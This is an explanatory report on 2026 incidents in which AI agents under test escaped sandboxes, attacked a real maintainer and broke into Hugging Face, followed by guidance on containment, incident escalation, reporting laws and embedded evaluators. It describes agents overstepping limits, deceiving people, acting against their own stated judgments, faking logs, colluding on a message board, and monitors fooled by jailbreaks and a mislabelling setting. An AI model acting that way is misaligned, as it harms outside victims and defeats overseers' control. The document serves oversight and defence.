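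This activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models, then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the people the agents had contacted. AISI has found no real-world harm from the activity, though a few actions had limited effects outside the test. It concedes that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

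The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is hard to generalise from. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The five models with no recorded actions had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that acted this way in one run out of five would still have no incidents in nine independent runs about 13% of the time.

In some runs, an error in AISI's instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. But agents acted the same way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to keep their activity off the open internet, because it hadn't thought this necessary for models trained to behave well.

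### Would telling the agent have helped?

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated this for AISI by replaying the most serious run in a simulation. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the agent continue or asked it about the maintainer. A program without internet access generated the responses to the agent's actions.

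With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section ordering it not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 samples (12%), though with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. An evaluator would normally put such an order in the agent's instructions, where it might work better than in a summary.

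Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they had said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question, as the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Even so, if an organisation checks an agent by asking whether it would break a rule, the agent could say no and then break it.

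The models' written reasoning was not much more reliable. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included explicit reasoning about real harm. Mythos 5 often justified its actions with bad arguments. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants also keep these files. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning could accept such an argument, and Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

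The replay was itself a simulation, so some models may have recognised it as one. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part because it did so too often. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but they suspect this was partly because it realised that it might be in an alignment test. They advise taking bad behaviour in a simulation seriously even if the model says that nothing is real. Mythos 5 had wrongly said this about a real maintainer.

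### A safer sandbox

After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most evaluation could resume. With support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AISI had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring each evaluation as it runs, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments.

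On 12 November the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*. It mainly covers tests of cyber capabilities in which agents can run code or use networks and credentials, or in which evaluators have reduced the model's safeguards. ASD advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, and warns them not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The three attacks in 25 samples illustrate the risk of relying on these alone.

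Together with Lu's proposals and the changes at OpenAI, this advice points to a sandbox with seven features.

| Feature | What it means | Why July's events support it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent containment boundary | Controls outside the sandbox protect the real world, and no agent can alter them | OpenAI's agents took over a service that stood between them and the internet |
| Least access | An agent gets only the tools, data and permissions its task requires | AISI's agents needed to download tools, but could also contact strangers |
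| Approved destinations only | The network blocks every connection that is not on a list | Nothing limited AISI's agents to the sites they needed |
| Short-lived credentials | Each run has its own login, which expires when the run ends | Many of OpenAI's runs shared one login to the software service |
| Disposable machines | Staff delete the machine and its storage after each run | Later agents at OpenAI found and reused material that earlier ones had left in shared storage |
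| Live oversight | Someone can see what the agent is doing and stop it | Agents acted for about three days at AISI and 11 at OpenAI before the alerts that led to a full response |
| Complete shutdown | Stopping an agent also ends the work it has delegated or scheduled | OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |

The containment boundary matters most because it has to work when the other controls fail. If two independent controls each fail in one run out of 100, both fail in one run out of 10,000. But if the same administrator account manages both, an agent that obtains the account defeats them together, and the second control adds little. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) therefore describes containment as a rule that the whole system must keep enforcing, rather than a place that encloses the agent. AISI (2026) now also holds that an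 evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

A list of approved destinations gives less protection if one of them can pass messages on to other systems. OpenAI had approved the software service that its agents used to get out of the sandbox. Evaluators should check what each approved service can connect to, and give agents a copy of it that can't connect to anything else.

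Someone also has to test the controls. Lu proposes an independent verifier, which might try to connect to a forbidden site from inside the sandbox and then check a separate record of network traffic to see whether it succeeded. The verifier repeats the test after any change that could affect the control. Testing whether a connection is blocked is much easier than predicting what an agent will do, because blocking it doesn't require understanding the agent's plan. But the tests need to be demanding. When OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its rebuilt environment, the models found new paths to the internet, according to *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

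Lu recommends silent monitoring, in which the agent never learns what the monitor has found, because feedback could teach it what to hide. AISI wants monitoring that can block an action as it happens, but the agent may well notice this. Evaluators can do both by blocking only actions that could affect the outside world. Lu suggests that several supervisors, human or AI, first assess the riskiest actions separately. This takes time and money, so evaluators should decide beforehand which actions need it.

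Shutting down an agent is harder than closing a program. The agent may have passed work to another agent, scheduled a task for the next day or saved instructions that other programs will read. It may also have set up a task that starts when the agent stops sending a regular signal, in which case staff must disable that task first. Lu proposes keeping a record of everything each agent starts, where no agent can edit it, and using the record to cancel tasks and revoke access. Staff should rehearse this, as the Australian guidance advises. But shutdown cannot recall data that has already left or undo a change to another organisation's system.

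### What a closed test can't measure

AISI had good reason to allow internet access in the test. Human attackers look up documentation and download tools, so a model may seem less capable in a closed test than it would be in a criminal's hands. A closed test also can't show how real people would respond, since a simulated maintainer might accept code that a real one would refuse, or the reverse. A model that recognises the simulation may also behave better than usual.

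Evaluators can reduce these problems by bringing more of the outside world into the sandbox. An archived web page is usually as good as a live one for reading documentation, and evaluators can copy in software tools before the test. Lu also suggests placing a simulated external system between the sandbox and the outer boundary. An agent that escapes the sandbox would find a realistic target there, and evaluators could watch what it did without putting anyone at risk.

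Closed tests can reveal bad behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes a test of the model before its release, with its classifiers off. The model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, but every action was simulated, so no outsider was in danger. If it had attempted none, the result would have been harder for AISI to interpret.

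AISI no longer grants agents internet access by default and requires evaluators to justify it. The case is strongest when evaluators need to learn something they couldn't learn from copies of websites, such as how an agent copes with sites that change from hour to hour. They should still restrict the agent to named sites and have a person approve anything it wants to post or send. They should monitor even read-only access, because an agent can send data out in a request for a web page.

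The riskiest combination is the one AISI used, open internet access with safeguards off. Evaluators can usually avoid it by measuring the model's capabilities in a closed test without safeguards, and the product's behavior in a separate test with limited internet access and all safeguards on. The results can differ greatly. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The boundary would still be necessary after such a reduction. If the rate fell from one run in 50 to one in 5,000, a million runs would include about 200 attacks.

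Two separate tests do not show how a model without safeguards would behave on the real internet. The answer could be valuable because criminals might one day create those conditions. But a live test would put people at risk who, like the maintainer, had not agreed to take part. Evaluators should first try building a better simulation or recruiting organisations willing to let the agent attack their systems.

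### Testing an office assistant

Suppose the benefits agency wants an assistant that reads staff email, searches files, drafts replies and books appointments. The agency doesn't need to know how dangerous the underlying model could be, so it can leave the supplier's safeguards on. With those on, it doesn't need several supervisors or a simulated external system, but the assistant could still send an applicant's records to the wrong person.

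The IT manager should give the assistant a test account with invented emails, files and appointments, and no access to real ones. The mail server should deliver the assistant's messages only to test mailboxes. Telling the assistant not to email outsiders isn't enough, because an email it reads may contain hidden instructions to do so. ASD considers this problem, known as prompt injection, impossible to fix and recommends controls around the model, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. Testers can plant such instructions in a few of the invented emails, as Kota does with documents, and see whether the server blocks any resulting messages.

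The test login should expire at the end of each day, and the IT manager should restore the account from a clean copy before the next round so that a saved note or mail rule from one test can't affect another. A member of staff should read the log of what the assistant did as well as its replies, and should be able to turn the assistant off without asking permission.

The agency should also test the off switch. A tester can ask the assistant to send an email in an hour, turn the assistant off and check whether the email arrives. If it does, the supplier must explain how to cancel scheduled work, and the agency should repeat the test before the assistant has access to any real applicant's address.

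An agency without an IT department could share a test environment with other agencies. Lu argues it should then be able to reuse their evidence about the environment's controls. It would still have to check its own assistant's permissions and the software the assistant connects to.

Once the assistant has passed testing, the agency can introduce it in steps. ASD (2026) recommends giving agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the directorate also wants people to approve sensitive or high-impact actions. The assistant might spend its first month only drafting replies, then start booking internal meetings by itself. A caseworker should still approve any message to an applicant about money.

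## Escalating and reporting harms, 2025 and 2026

Controls on a tool are of little use if nobody acts when one fails. On-call staff at OpenAI investigated an alert about an evaluation and advised letting it run. Two weeks later, agents in the same evaluation broke into Hugging Face. An escalation path makes such a mistake less likely because the organisation decides beforehand who may raise a concern, how to rate its severity, who must respond and by when, who can stop the tool, and when to tell people outside the organisation.

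### A missing allergy

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that condenses each patient's record into a one-page summary for the doctor taking over on the next shift. It writes 400 summaries a day. At 9.10 one Tuesday, a nurse is about to give a patient amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, when she sees from his wristband that he is allergic to it. His record mentions the allergy, but the summary the doctor relied on does not. She withholds the drug, and the patient is unharmed.

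Anyone who notices a problem, including patients and their relatives, should be able to report it through a single phone number or form. They shouldn't have to prove that the AI caused it, or go through a manager who may have pushed for the tool. The nurse calls the duty safety officer, who immediately saves the summary, a copy of the record as it stood and the assistant's version number, because by the next day someone might have corrected the summary and erased the evidence.

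The officer then rates the report on a scale that the hospital agreed before it introduced the assistant.

| Level | Worst plausible harm | Who must answer, and by when | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Death or permanent injury | Duty manager in 15 minutes, medical director in an hour | Stop the tool |
| 3 | Injury that needs treatment, or a leak of patient data | Head of the service in four hours | Restrict the tool to unaffected uses, or stop it |
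| 2 | Delay or extra work | Head of the service in two working days | Warn users |
| 1 | Inconvenience | Evaluation team in two weeks | Add it to the list of faults |

The scale measures the harm that could plausibly happen. The nurse's report would be level 1 if rated by its outcome, but the officer chooses level 4 because an allergic reaction to penicillin can kill and the assistant is still writing summaries. The officer leaves likelihood out of this first rating because nobody yet knows how often the fault occurs, but can lower the rating later. If most level 4 reports turn out to be trivial, the hospital should tighten the definition before managers start ignoring the calls.

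If the duty manager doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the call goes automatically to the medical director. The duty manager can switch the assistant off without asking anyone, but only the medical director can switch it back on, after a report from the evaluation team. Restarting has the stricter rule because doing it too early could lead to a patient's death, while a needless stop gives doctors a few hours of extra reading.

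This reasoning depends on doctors still being able to work from the full record. If they couldn't, stopping the tool would be dangerous too. Saul (2026), who manages a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, recommends preparing a decision tree that covers what an organisation can isolate without breaking its service, and the consequences of doing nothing. The hospital's tree includes the option of switching off summaries only for patients with allergies. The duty manager rejects this option because the assistant may be leaving out other things as well, and turns the assistant off on every ward at 9.40.

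The old summaries are still in use, so pharmacists compare every summary written since the assistant's last update, 11 days earlier, with the hospital's allergy list. Of 4,400 summaries, 660 are for patients with a drug allergy, and 66 of these omit it. Three patients received a drug they were allergic to, and one of them needed treatment for a rash that staff had blamed on an infection. Nobody had reported this injury before the near miss prompted the check. That day, the hospital tells the three patients, and also the supplier because other hospitals may have the same version.

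The supplier finds that the update reduced the amount of text the assistant could read. When a record was too long, the software dropped the oldest entries, and many allergies date from decades ago. The fault therefore mainly affected older and chronically ill patients, and a test on short records would have missed it.

As its corrective action, the supplier makes the software copy allergies directly from the hospital's list, without using the language model. A separate program holds back any summary that doesn't match the list. The evaluation team reruns the 66 failed cases and 300 other long records and finds no omissions. By the rule of three, 300 clean results still allow an error rate of about 1%, which would mean about four omissions a week. So the team also tests the separate program by deleting allergies from finished summaries and checking that it holds back every altered summary.

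On day 16 the medical director lets one ward use the assistant again, and on day 30 all of them. The safety officer closes the case on day 60, after a month without an omission and written confirmation that the supplier has warned its other customers. The officer also tells the nurse what changed because of her call, since people who never hear what happened to their reports tend to stop making them.

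### The October 2026 practices

After the July incidents, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance for organisations that train or test agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for AI.) The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations whose highly capable agents work on long tasks with little supervision, but the practices may also apply to deployers.

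The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or means of oversight. A near miss is an event that caused no control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

By these definitions, the missing allergy is neither a control incident nor a near miss, because the assistant was doing its assigned task and did it badly. It also isn't a control incident if an office assistant obeys an attacker's instructions hidden in an email. It would be one if the assistant decided by itself to get round a restriction and send an applicant's records to an outside website. If the network blocked the attempt, it would probably be a near miss. A press statement from the NSA (2026) describes control incidents as actions with real-world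 impacts, but the guidance also counts those that affect nobody outside the organisation. A laboratory that relied on the press statement might leave out an escape it had contained and lose a useful warning.

The first stage, preparation, consists of technical controls (practice 1) and staff readiness (practice 2). Many of the controls, such as least access and approved destinations, also appear in the safer sandbox. The agencies also want operators to tell agents explicitly what is out of bounds, and to look for ways an agent could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Both people and AI systems should attack the controls before use, but AI systems should do so only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems.

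For staff readiness, the agencies recommend severity scoring, drills, independent auditors and a channel for outside reports. They list severity scores as an area for future work and don't supply a common scale. Until one exists, two laboratories could rate the same escape differently, which would mislead anyone comparing their incident counts.

In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, thinks few organisations are prepared for AI failures. In one of its drills, a data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes, which officials are using to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The scenario is good because it involves no break-in, so a security team might not think the problem was its job. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) addresses its incident response material to senior managers and the people who write AI rules, as well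 as security teams.

Detection requires watching for unexpected activity (practice 3) and checking and protecting the monitors (practice 4). Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates AI models, testified to Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, because there is too much data for people to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). A laboratory can check such a monitor by planting forbidden actions in the logs. A monitor that catches 45 of 50 probably misses around a tenth of actions like those, but it may miss far more of the kinds nobody thought to plant.

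The response stage covers preserving evidence (practice 5) and shutdown (practice 6), which can conflict. Turning off a machine may erase the record of what an agent was doing, but leaving it on to watch the agent may let the harm continue. The hospital's safety officer needed only a minute to save a summary. If an agent is inside another company's systems, staff should probably cut its network connection first and then preserve the machine. Johnson reports that the agencies want companies to have policies on when to take a model or test offline, which would save staff from arguing about it during an incident.

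During recovery, an organisation has to verify and strengthen its containment before agents resume work (practice 7). The escape a day after OpenAI restarted its tests in July shows why. According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart, once they know the risks. Executives have the authority to make these decisions, but they may have the most to lose from a delay. They should have to read the evaluation team's report and record their reasons if they overrule it.

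The last stage is reporting to affected parties (practice 8), the government (practice 9) and the public (practice 10).

### Who looks after the victims

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The agencies did include one practice on coordinating with affected parties and another that includes a channel for their reports. But the whole document is voluntary, so a company whose systems an agent has damaged can't insist on either.

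Hugging Face announced the July break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. A victim in that position needs to know which accounts the agent used, what it copied or changed, whether it left anything behind, and who can answer questions at night. A laboratory could promise this information within, say, 24 hours of linking its agent to an incident on someone else's system, and add to it as the investigation continues. The promise would be worth little without fast monitoring, because the 24 hours would start only once the laboratory had made that link.

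The question of who is responsible for what had already come up at a NIST workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, attended by more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. In their opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories: attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data, and harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI. The missing allergy would fall into the second category.

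NIST's November bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises the workshop's report. It lists five main areas for future work: updating NIST's general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, exploring new resources for model developers, improving monitoring and evidence collection, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. These are the participants' views of what is missing, and the workshop didn't test any remedy.

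The unclear responsibilities would matter most to the hospital. It could switch the assistant off, but only the supplier could repair it or identify the other hospitals with the same version. The hospital's contract should name a contact at the supplier, set a deadline for answering serious reports and require the supplier to warn other customers.

### Legal deadlines

Unlike the October practices, several laws require reports to the authorities. Most apply to developers, and not all of them are in effect.

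| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
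| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days after learning of a serious incident; ten days for a death; two days for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Little practical effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply, from December 2027 |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury caused by the theft of a model's weights or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, could qualify only under the deception provision,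 and lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived anyone.

The Paypers reported in November 2026, in *New York RAISE Act*, that New York has opened registration for the developers its law covers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. A company subject to both state laws will in practice have to meet the 72-hour reporting deadline. Its first report may be incomplete or wrong, but the authorities can start asking questions while the logs still exist.

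All these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, not when the incident happens. A 72-hour limit wouldn't have shortened the week OpenAI took to connect the break-in with its own test. A company with poor monitoring can therefore meet every deadline and still report later than a careful competitor.

The European rule is the broadest of the three. It defines a serious incident as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the rule applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU's 2026 amendments postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay,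 and this duty already applies.

These rules would probably set no deadline for the hospital, because it isn't a developer. If the assistant counted as a medical device, medical device law would determine most of what the hospital and the supplier had to report. The hospital's own scale gives the duty manager 15 minutes, which would protect patients much sooner than a legal deadline measured in days.

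### Flaws that outsiders find

Researchers and users often find faults that a developer's own staff have missed, but they may have no way to report them to the developer. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with software security, where researchers have established ways to report bugs privately and companies have learned not to sue them for it. Someone who tests an AI model without permission may be breaking the company's terms of use, and risks losing their account or facing a legal claim. Some researchers therefore keep quiet, while others publish before anyone can fix the flaw.

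Longpre and colleagues propose three changes. Researchers would file standard reports giving the system and version, the steps that reproduce the flaw, and the policy it violates. Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of safety problems as well as security bugs. These programmes would include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow published rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company it might concern, because a flaw in one model often turns up in others.

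Suppose a researcher finds that the hospital's assistant drops old entries from long records. At present she might tell only its supplier. Under the proposal, the centre would also alert suppliers whose products shorten records the same way, and some of them could fix the fault before a nurse had to catch it.

A small team could spend its days rejecting plausible reports, since anyone can use a chatbot to write hundreds of them. Requiring steps that reproduce the flaw would help, because staff can run them automatically. Companies may also fear that attackers will claim to be researchers. The rules can address this by requiring testers to stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, take no more personal data than necessary and allow time for a repair. The safe harbour can waive only the company's own claims, so it can't protect a researcher from prosecutors, or from a hospital whose patient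 records she has opened.

SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. This is useful for disasters, but most of the flaws Longpre and colleagues have in mind would fall well short of the law's definition of such an incident.

### Staff who disagree with a release

Whistleblower laws offer limited help to an employee who objects to a release when nobody has broken a law and nothing has yet gone wrong. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the matter. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers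 must also provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it and quarterly updates to directors.

A safety tester who believes a model could help someone build a biological weapon would probably be covered. A colleague in marketing would have to rely on more general laws, as would a tester who only thought a launch was two months too early. Since August 2026, the EU has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff, but this protection also depends on a suspected breach.

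Suppose many employees at an AI company believe that its strongest internal model is too dangerous to release because it has been hard to contain in tests. Some think the company can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. Managers suggest keeping the model for internal use only and say they may delay the release, but they don't commit to either.

The employees who speak up may be more worried than their colleagues, so managers may not know how widespread the doubts are. But these employees know the unreleased model far better than any outsider does, and the July incidents make worries about containment credible.

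A company could learn more from an anonymous poll. Before each release decision, every evaluator would write down, without seeing colleagues' answers, whether the model should be released and which result mattered most in deciding. If more than a set share objected, say a quarter, the decision would pass from the product's executives to the board, which would have to answer the objections in writing. No single employee could veto a release. The poll would also have made it harder for OpenAI to discount the testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o in April 2025, because their doubts would have been recorded and counted.

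The same poll should cover internal use, because agents can do damage from inside a company without being released, as those at OpenAI did. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and forbids materially misleading statements about such risks. A safety employee with good reason to think a summary was misleading could report it to the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully punish them for doing so.

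## Bringing outside reviewers in, 2026

A company can use an anonymous poll to learn what its staff think of a release, but everyone who answers is on its payroll. Outside reviewers aren't employees, but they may still depend on the company if it pays their fee, chooses their questions or decides what they can publish.

### Five tests of independence

An organisation that wants independent feedback has to settle who pays, who chooses the questions, what the reviewer can see, who may publish, and whether the organisation must respond before the review starts. The usual arrangements differ a good deal on these points.

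| Reviewer | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | What they can see | Who may publish | Must the organisation respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers, who use the tool's ordinary interface | Grants, public bodies or the testers themselves | The testers | Inputs and outputs | The testers, unless an access agreement forbids it | No |
| Paid auditors | The organisation | The organisation, or a law or standard | Whatever records and staff the contract covers | Usually the organisation | Only if a law or the contract requires it |
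| Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's | Varies; some refuse a fee | Evaluators and developer negotiate | Internal models, records and some staff | The evaluators, after the developer removes confidential material | Depends on the agreement |
| Panels of users or affected people | Usually the organisation | Often the organisation | How the tool affects them, but little of how it works | Depends on the agreement | Seldom |

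Outside testers have the most freedom of these reviewers but the least access, while embedded evaluators have the most access but need the developer's permission. A reviewer who does well on the other four tests can still achieve nothing if the organisation doesn't have to respond. For example, Amsterdam's Participation Council advised against Smart Check, but the city carried on with it.

More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. It calls for evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern and that have no other significant business with them. Under its conditions, evaluators would have the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors, keep control of their reports and be able to speak directly to the board. Companies would let in several evaluation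 organisations and allow them to disagree in public.

The letter lets a company pay its evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on what they find. A fixed fee could still influence an evaluator who hopes for another contract, so the signatories also want funding that would continue even after an unflattering report. None of their five conditions requires the company to respond to the findings, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would add that requirement. A named senior employee would oversee the response, and the company would publish which recommendations it accepts, how it plans to carry them out and why it rejects the rest.

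### The case for working inside

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is inadequate. First, staff may have used the model internally long before then, and a misaligned model could already have tampered with its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent. Third, the model may recognise the test and behave better during it.

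Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, concludes that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. That seems right, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no pre-release test would have covered it. Apollo was working to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it stood to gain if companies accepted it.

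Behaviour can also change during training. *Embedded Assessments* cites research which found that the rate at which o3's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% while OpenAI was training it to be more capable. If a model later stopped mentioning tests but still adjusted its behaviour to them, the final version would seem unaffected, and evaluators would need to examine versions saved during training to see the earlier rise.

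*Embedded Assessments* proposes starting with three areas:

- **Monitoring of internal agents.** Do the monitors cover all the important activity and recognise harmful actions, and does someone review each alert in time to act?
- **Security controls.** Can an agent escape from its sandbox, or obtain credentials or computing power that its task doesn't require?
- **Alignment.** Does training reward bad behaviour, and will the current methods still work on the models that the company expects to have in three, six and twelve months?

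METR tried part of this at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. Changing one setting mislabelled an agent's activity, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. The monitors also missed work that agents delegated to other agents, because of a bug that Anthropic fixed within 24 hours of METR finding it. Simple jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, reliably fooled the monitors even when METR had warned the monitors about the attack.

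METR considered the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester outside the company would probably have missed it. The finding is the best evidence so far for embedding evaluators, though it comes from one person examining part of one company's monitoring. METR's public account doesn't mention anyone checking what happened after a monitor raised an alert.

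Such findings also go out of date as the company changes its systems. *Embedded Assessments* therefore recommends stationing evaluators at the company permanently, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. US regulators already station staff on site in other industries. The nuclear regulator has at least two inspectors at each power plant, and the OCC keeps examiners at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too friendly with the company's staff, so colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review their findings.

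### METR's six days at OpenAI

After the July break-in, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August. Two people from METR and one from Redwood did the work. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six.

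They established that about 1,200 agents had shared an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. One of the agents' main motives was to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, which is more specific than the motive in OpenAI's account.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to examine. If all three had read entries for eight hours on each of the six days, each would have had to read more than two a second. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, add that the models the investigators relied on included GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident.

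About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Agents had also learned to fake the record of their own commands. About 7% of the transcripts reviewed contained some faking, though Redwood Research describes all the faking it saw as small in scale.

According to The Decoder, METR now thinks investigators in such cases should be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the events, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, investigators could ask how the company had assembled the data, but they couldn't directly examine the relevant infrastructure data or run the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. They could therefore describe what this model had done but not test whether a different instruction would have stopped it.

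OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven specific questions and a set period. According to Jackson and Ford, the investigators could examine only 26 June to 13 July, and METR says they concentrated mostly on the last week of that period. This left out the first warnings in late May and the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems after the break-in.

Under the publication terms, METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR states at the start of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This lets readers gauge how much the cuts matter without revealing what they were. But the outcome depended on OpenAI's restraint, because the agreement allowed much heavier cuts.

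Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting respected researchers, but object that the company chose the investigators, controlled what they saw and would decide what to do about the findings. METR's Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers, agrees that investigations shouldn't depend on companies volunteering for them.

### Turning access into evidence

Companies can give outside reviewers access without anyone learning much. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this problem in response to the companies' promises, and asks how to make the results of access useful. METR's investigators, for example, greatly revised their understanding of the agents' goals during their last visit, when they received a much fuller set of data. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would still have had access to OpenAI, but would probably have published a worse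 explanation.

The methods are also immature. Participants at a workshop that Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) summarised in April concluded that many existing evaluation practices suit agents badly, because agents act over long periods and pursue open-ended goals. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluation.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting from a developer's specific safety claim and trying to verify or refute it. In its work at OpenAI, Apollo plans to examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

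One confirmed attempt would refute the company's claim about internal use. Confirming the claim is much harder because, by the rule of three, even 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts with no attempts could not rule out a rate of one attempt per 1,000 transcripts.

Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Better methods would not help with that lack of influence.

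### OpenAI's terms and the evaluators' funding

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, shortly after Anthropic made a similar commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control | Six people for four months; two public reports |
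| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors is planned | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December; no fee |

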